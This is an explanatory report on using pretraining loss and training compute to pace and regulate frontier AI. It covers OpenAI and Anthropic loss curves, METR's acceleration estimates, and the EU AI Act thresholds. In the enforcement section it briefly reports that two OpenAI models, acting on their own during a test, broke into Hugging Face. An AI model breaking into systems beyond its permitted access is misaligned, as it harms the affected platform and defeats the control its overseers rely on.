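| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects |

The first three rows record what happened, and only the last, which is also the vaguest, is a forecast. Pachocki suggests one candidate, a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining that could come as early as 2027. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, AI itself would contribute to those discoveries. But "transformative" has no test set or pass mark, so nobody could use the last row to check the forecast afterwards.

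*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is hard to verify, but neither OpenAI's record nor the commentary on it contains a counterexample. Controlled studies have found loss thresholds for particular tests, such as MMLU, but only after some models had crossed them.

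Pachocki's post acknowledges some of this, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that the post names. Two bear directly on the next range of losses: perplexity is not tied to evaluations that people can act on, and its floor is unknown.

The floor is the constant c in the GPT-4 formula, and it affects how soon a model will reach the next range. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor halves with every tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better training methods. If the floor is 0.60, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.68, it takes a hundred times as much. A developer who knew exactly which abilities appear at 0.70 might still not know whether they were months or years away.

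Pachocki still argues that loss can signal emergent abilities before anyone has explicitly tested for them, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to test a model more widely, but someone still has to decide what to test for.

### The acceleration of 2026

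METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, analysed the figures two days after OpenAI published them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the models' losses plotted against release date. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

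Someone who had extended the old line from February to November 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02, but on METR's fit it fell by about 0.12. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.761. OpenAI would enter the range from 0.70 to 0.68 in five or six months at the new rate, but in about three or four years at the old rate.

The sevenfold figure is uncertain. METR puts the acceleration at between four and ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, and any such ratio depends on where the analyst puts the bend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's own capability index, compares bends at two models released only months apart. Progress became 1.86 times as fast with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast with it at Opus 4.6.

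Part of the change could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, and that OpenAI admits the set of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, but mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and GPT-4o would look worse than it was. That could hide progress in 2024, but on its own it wouldn't explain a steep fall two years later.

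If the acceleration is real, one fairly ordinary explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the time of METR's bend. gw doesn't claim that this account is definitely true, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found.

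If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used its backlog of ideas. If AI systems are instead speeding up the research, the new rate could last or increase. The 13 losses are consistent with both explanations. OpenAI's graph plots loss against date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training compute. With that plot, outsiders could check whether the 2026 models follow the scaling law for the older ones or whether OpenAI changed its recipe.

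### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and now adds a great deal of capability.

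The evidence is a set of models with nearly equal losses but very different abilities. Anthropic measured ability with its in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. 机器之心 reports the figures.

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
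| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points between June 2024 and February 2025 with no visible change in loss. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 is the worst case for a forecaster. Its loss is clearly lower than o3's, but its score is 12 points lower, so someone who knew only the losses would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

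These comparisons show that loss alone did not capture most of what improved in that period. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's full curve, which moved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the later models also write much more before they answer and the companies may have changed other things between releases.

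Loss tracks scores more closely among Anthropic's models from June 2026 onwards. 机器之心 lists the loss and score of seven of them, from Fable 5 (0.250 and 169.9) to the strongest internal model in November (0.225 and 186.3). In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is an internal model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less. However, Anthropic was improving its post-training over the same months, so almost any measure that got better with time would have ranked these models well.

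A faster fall in loss also does not bring a matching rise in ability. According to METR's analysis, the rise in OpenAI's capability scores did not accelerate in 2026 by nearly as large a factor as the fall in its loss. The two trends also changed pace at different times. Epoch AI, the research group behind the public version of the index, found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's loss hardly changed for more than a year after those first reasoning models appeared.

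In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that the mismatch between loss and benchmark scores arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. Loss measures how well the base model predicts existing text, so a model with a mediocre loss can still score well on benchmarks if it makes good use of a long chain of reasoning. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

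The two-step forecast that works on model ladders depends on a stable relationship between loss and score. For frontier models, that relationship has changed at least once, when reasoning models arrived, and may have changed again in 2026.

### Two companies, two scales

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The losses in the table range from 0.279 for one company to 0.904 for the other, but this doesn't mean that Claude predicts text three times as well as GPT-4o.

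Suppose two models predict a passage of 4,000 characters equally well, and each gives it a total negative log-probability of 800. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other's splits it into 800 longer tokens, its loss per token is 1.00. A company that divided by characters instead would report 0.20. Repetitive code is also easier to predict than a novel, so the choice of test text can change the reported loss more than several years of progress would.

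Capability scores are easier to compare across companies, but they are still not equivalent. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A gap of a few points, such as the 3 points between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, is therefore weak evidence of which model is better. Comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable, and Kaplan's argument is based mainly on those.

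The two curves offer some evidence about the cause of the acceleration. Between March 2023 and February 2025, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the best internal model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or by about 0.043 a year. That is 2.4 times as fast, well short of OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, even though it includes an unreleased model of the kind that METR left out for OpenAI. The calculation is rough because it uses only the endpoints of each period. But if AI-driven research were the main cause of OpenAI's acceleration, one might expect a similar acceleration at Anthropic, and the smaller change there fits gw's explanation better.

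### Abilities that arrive after pretraining

What people will be able to do with a base model depends on prompts, tools and post-training as well as its weights. A better prompt may draw out an ability the model already has, for instance by having it write out the steps of a calculation. Tools can supply what the model lacks, so a model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can write and run a short program instead. Post-training changes the weights, and may strengthen an ability that was too unreliable to use or teach a new one.

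Further training on human feedback barely changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The GPT-4 report gives 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the version that OpenAI had trained further. For that kind of test, a good forecast of the base model was also a good forecast of the product.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, even though OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that with these methods, a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of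 the pretraining compute.

To illustrate the saving, Epoch AI compares spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with spending $20 million and $2 million. In early 2024, a forecaster with a perfect scaling law would have correctly predicted the ability of a $20 million base model but been badly wrong about the system a company could build from it a year later, because nobody had yet published the post-training method involved.

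The gap can be even larger for agents. Most of the base models that Yu and colleagues tested fixed no software bugs, but their post-trained versions fixed many. An examiner who saw only the base models could easily have concluded that the ability was absent.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress does not show up as lower loss. The study covers open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, so researchers can measure the loss of their base models directly. Among models with the same base-model loss, capability scores still rose over time, 52% as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the best score rises by 10 points a year, about 5 of those points would come without any improvement in loss. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture.

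Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models, particularly if an agreed limit on loss pushed them to focus entirely on post-training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human. If so, the most consequential ability on a developer's list could emerge with no further fall in loss.

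A developer can partly allow for this by forecasting the finished system instead of the base model. *Hinted Scaling Laws* did this for several families of post-trained models, but each forecast assumed that the larger model would get much the same post-training as the smaller ones. Frontier developers keep changing their post-training, even after release, so a forecast that was right at launch may no longer describe the product six months later.

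### What people expected

Forecasters outside the companies have neither the model ladders nor the training plans, so they have to predict research and spending in addition to the curve. On 24 October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on other subjects, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

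Todd's own forecast was also wrong. Todd had been more bullish than most and predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

Part of the 62-point error comes from the S-shape of such curves. On the invented sigmoid used earlier, raising the score from 32% to 94% takes about 15 times as much compute. When a benchmark is on the steep part of its curve, a forecaster who is moderately wrong about the underlying progress can be very wrong about the score. Forecasting a single benchmark's score on a single date is therefore a hard test, and harder than the one OpenAI set itself with GPT-4, where the compute and the recipe were already fixed.

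The steepness of a benchmark can't fully explain the low forecasts, though, because the forecasters also underestimated quantities with no ceiling. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed $100 billion in July.

Even close observers had trouble recognising the change while it was happening. Earlier in 2026, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Anthropic's Mythos model broke from the existing trend. Todd judged then that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly.

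The company leaders may have the better record because they see unreleased models and internal loss curves months before anyone else. But they also have a commercial reason to be optimistic whatever they know, and optimism alone would have scored well over 18 months in which nearly everything arrived early. Only a period of slower progress would show which explanation is right.

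## What regulators use in place of emergence

The final AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, but officials first look at how much compute was used to train it. A company has to plan its compute before training starts, so it can report the figure while the model's abilities are still unknown. This solves the timing problem of the emergence criterion, although compute does not measure ability.

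### From a definition to a number

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many products. Models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release are exempt. The definition does not mention scale, so an official can apply it to one model without comparing it to smaller ones. But it sets no threshold for generality or competence.

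The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission used this criterion because it decided that general-purpose models vary too much for a precise list of the abilities and tasks a model must have. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

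The figure of 10²³ comes from a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, are general enough to count as general-purpose. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size at between 7.5·10²² and 6.5·10²³ FLOP. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, had used the least compute and fell below 10²³, while one with 600 million parameters was above it. The Commission prefers compute because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number. By this criterion the full GPT-3 would qualify, but the 13-billion-parameter version, which was the first to show some skill at three-digit arithmetic, would not.

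The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model above the line is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well, and a model below the line is general-purpose if it competently does a wide range. The guidelines work through a series of examples, including these:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
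| Generates text but can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No, if it does nothing else well |

The exception for transcription depends on what the model can do, regardless of what its maker intended. A company that trains only on recordings and transcripts can be fairly sure in advance that the exception will apply. Training on varied text, even for a single product, removes that assurance because the model may also learn other tasks.

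### Systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from "high-impact capabilities". These match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then test the model, including adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

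The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. Companies allocate chips before a large training run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. One formula it suggests is

C = N · L · H · U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is the peak number of operations per second for each chip, and U is the share of that peak they achieve. Suppose a company plans to run 4,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and expects to achieve 40% of the peak. The run will take about 8.3·10²⁴ FLOP. The company could also multiply 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and a model with 115 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens gives the same answer.

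The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. Meeting this standard is much easier than forecasting a single task score, because a company chooses its own chips and schedule.

Companies must also count the compute they use for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating private training data, including any data they throw away. They don't have to count the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, or training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the larger one's outputs. A distilled model may therefore be much more capable than expected from its reported compute.

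### Arguing a model out of the category, or into it

A company can argue in its notification that the model will not have high-impact capabilities. If the model doesn't exist yet, the European Commission asks for forecasts of its benchmark results, "for example based on scaling analyses". Making this case with forecasts is difficult because the company has to show that abilities will be absent, and zero scores from small models can't show that. A forecast using hints or fine-tuning would be better evidence.

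The burden of proof is on the company, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The company cannot win by pointing to safety measures, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. A company that wins must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first four as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. A European Commission Q&A page also lists capability evaluations and the model's number of users, scalability and access to tools.

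A company can tell the Commission most of the first four before training. Evaluations require a trained model, and users can be counted only after release. Designation is therefore how the Act can deal with a fairly small model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable, but somebody has to notice the capability first. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

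### Since enforcement began

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, gain access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

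The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's *Article 51*, whose text includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. It can change the figure through a delegated act, a legal measure that doesn't require a new statute. As of early December, the Commission appears to have issued neither a delegated act on the threshold nor a designation.

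The first serious problem came from the behaviour of two OpenAI models, which the company confirmed in July had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from within a test, acting on their own. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to use its powers more actively. By October, incidents at AI laboratories had become the first test of enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Officials can use a notification of training compute to decide which models to watch, but they would not have foreseen the break-in from it.

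The Commission has since opened complaint channels for the public, for companies that build on general-purpose models, and for whistleblowers. All three can bring it information about a model's behaviour that a compute figure doesn't contain.

### One model from plan to release

Before training, the company with 4,000 chips knows that its model will generate text and use about 8.3·10²⁴ FLOP. It should therefore expect the model to count as general-purpose, but it has no reason yet to notify the Commission of a systemic risk. It hasn't established that the model will be able to do any particular task, and the legal classification doesn't require it to.

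Suppose that after pretraining, the company decides to spend another 2.5·10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning. The total will be about 1.08·10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. The two weeks begin when the company knows that the total will pass the threshold, even if it hasn't yet. The company can't avoid this by calling the result a new model, because the Commission counts everything the company does after the large pretraining run starts as part of the same model's life.

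Once training is complete, officials and the company can test the model against the definition. If it is far behind the best models, that result is a much stronger argument against the systemic-risk label than any forecast could have been. If it does well across many subjects, the tests confirm that it is general-purpose.

After the model is released, there is also evidence about how many people use it, which tools they connect to it and what goes wrong. Other companies may also change it. According to the European Commission's answers on the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider with its own duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be about 3.6·10²⁴ FLOP. Snell and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning can be enough to make a failing model succeed at a task, so a company could give this model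 a new ability with a tiny fraction of the compute that would make it a provider.

### What a compute threshold misses

The recital that explains the threshold, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". The Commission's guidelines, however, describe compute as only "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

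Figures from Anthropic show how imperfect a measure training compute has become. In the 4 December 2026 post where he discussed loss as a possible limit on AI development, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) reports. Many used considerably less. The figure includes post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

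That matters most for American state law, where the threshold is ten times the EU's. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What a model above the line is |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | More than 10²³, plus language, images or video | General-purpose, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
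| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | A frontier model |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | A frontier model |

SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's figure is comparable with the California threshold. Most of the company's 2026 models are therefore not frontier models under that law, though some were among the best in the world at release. The disclosure doesn't give a figure for each model, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had previously guessed the Opus 4 models took about 3·10²⁶ FLOP. If outsiders who follow the subject closely can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator can't check compliance by estimating compute from a model's performance.

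According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on the same day that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models. He also argued that relying on that threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵. It expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and considers that reasonable.

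Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP will take less than 10²⁵ a little over two years later. A fixed threshold would cover the first model with that ability but miss later ones.

The EU's threshold can also cover models it wasn't meant to. It is supposed to pick out models that match the most advanced ones, but as companies build larger models, more of them will pass 10²⁵ without being close to the frontier. Raising the threshold would spare those companies but miss more of the efficient models, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single value can solve both problems, because models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability, for instance if they learned from different text.

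### Why compute is still a useful first filter

The best argument for using compute is that it is the only measure both available before training and simple to state. Developers can forecast the loss before training too, but losses can't be compared between companies the way counts of operations can. The European Commission also wanted a criterion that small companies could check easily, and a start-up that trains with 10²¹ FLOP can see immediately that it is far below the threshold.

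Compute is also harder to disguise than ability. A company can make a model look weak by giving it a bad prompt or training it to fail certain tests. Uuk and colleagues feared that companies might do this under a performance threshold. To hide a large training run, a company would have to conceal thousands of chips and weeks of electricity use. It could still exploit the counting rules, for example by training a large model that it never sells and distilling it into a smaller one.

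These errors are less serious under the AI Act because both kinds can be corrected. Passing the threshold creates a presumption that a company can challenge, and the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses. A company whose model is wrongly flagged must notify the Commission, argue its case, and meet the heavier duties until the Commission accepts its argument. A miss is worse, because the Commission has to find a model that no company had to report, and its evaluation staff is small.

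McCandlish regards compute as an important foundation of AI development and does not want to abandon compute thresholds. But IT之家 reports that McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs. Both can change while the size of training runs stays the same.

### Testing for generality directly

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned a study of what a capability test could look like. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, started from theories of human intelligence and drew up a list of 14 cognitive abilities. To make testing practical, they reduced these to four domains:

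- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Their study expresses its authors' views, not the Commission's. It proposes to measure each domain with Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), which rates every test question by how much of each ability it demands. Finding a date in a short letter demands little attention and search, while finding two clauses that contradict each other in a long contract demands a lot. An examiner can then see the level of demand at which a model begins to fail. This is more informative than an average score, which also depends on how many easy questions a benchmark contains. ADeLe also reduces the problem of near-duplicate tasks, because a hundred similar questions still count towards the same few domains.

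The examiner then has to combine the four results into one measure of generality. Burden and colleagues consider several kinds of average, and the choice can decide the outcome. If one model scores 0.6 in every domain and another scores 0.9 in three and 0.1 in the fourth, the second model has the higher arithmetic mean (0.7 against 0.6) but the lower geometric mean (about 0.52 against 0.6).

| Way of combining the scores | Even model | Uneven model |
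|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With a pass mark of 0.55, the even model is general-purpose by all three averages, but the uneven model qualifies only by the arithmetic mean. Measurement can't settle whether a serious weakness in one domain makes a model less general, so somebody has to decide. Burden and colleagues deliberately set no pass mark and recommend no average. They expect regulators to revise these choices as the technology changes, and aimed for an approach that would stay useful for about two years.

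They call their procedure a "gold standard", and it is much closer to the wording of the Act than a count of operations is. It would classify a transcription model as narrow without a special exception, and it would identify a capable model even if that model was trained with little compute. The guidelines leave room for this approach, since the Commission may in future consider benchmarks when it decides whether a model is general-purpose.

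However, the procedure needs a trained model, and some of the Act's duties begin earlier. A company could wait for the test results before writing the technical documents for a general-purpose model, because the Act requires them when the model goes on the market. But the company also needs a copyright policy, which the European Commission expects it to apply throughout the model's life, starting with the large pretraining run. If the company found out that its model was general-purpose only by testing the finished model, it would already have chosen and used the training text.
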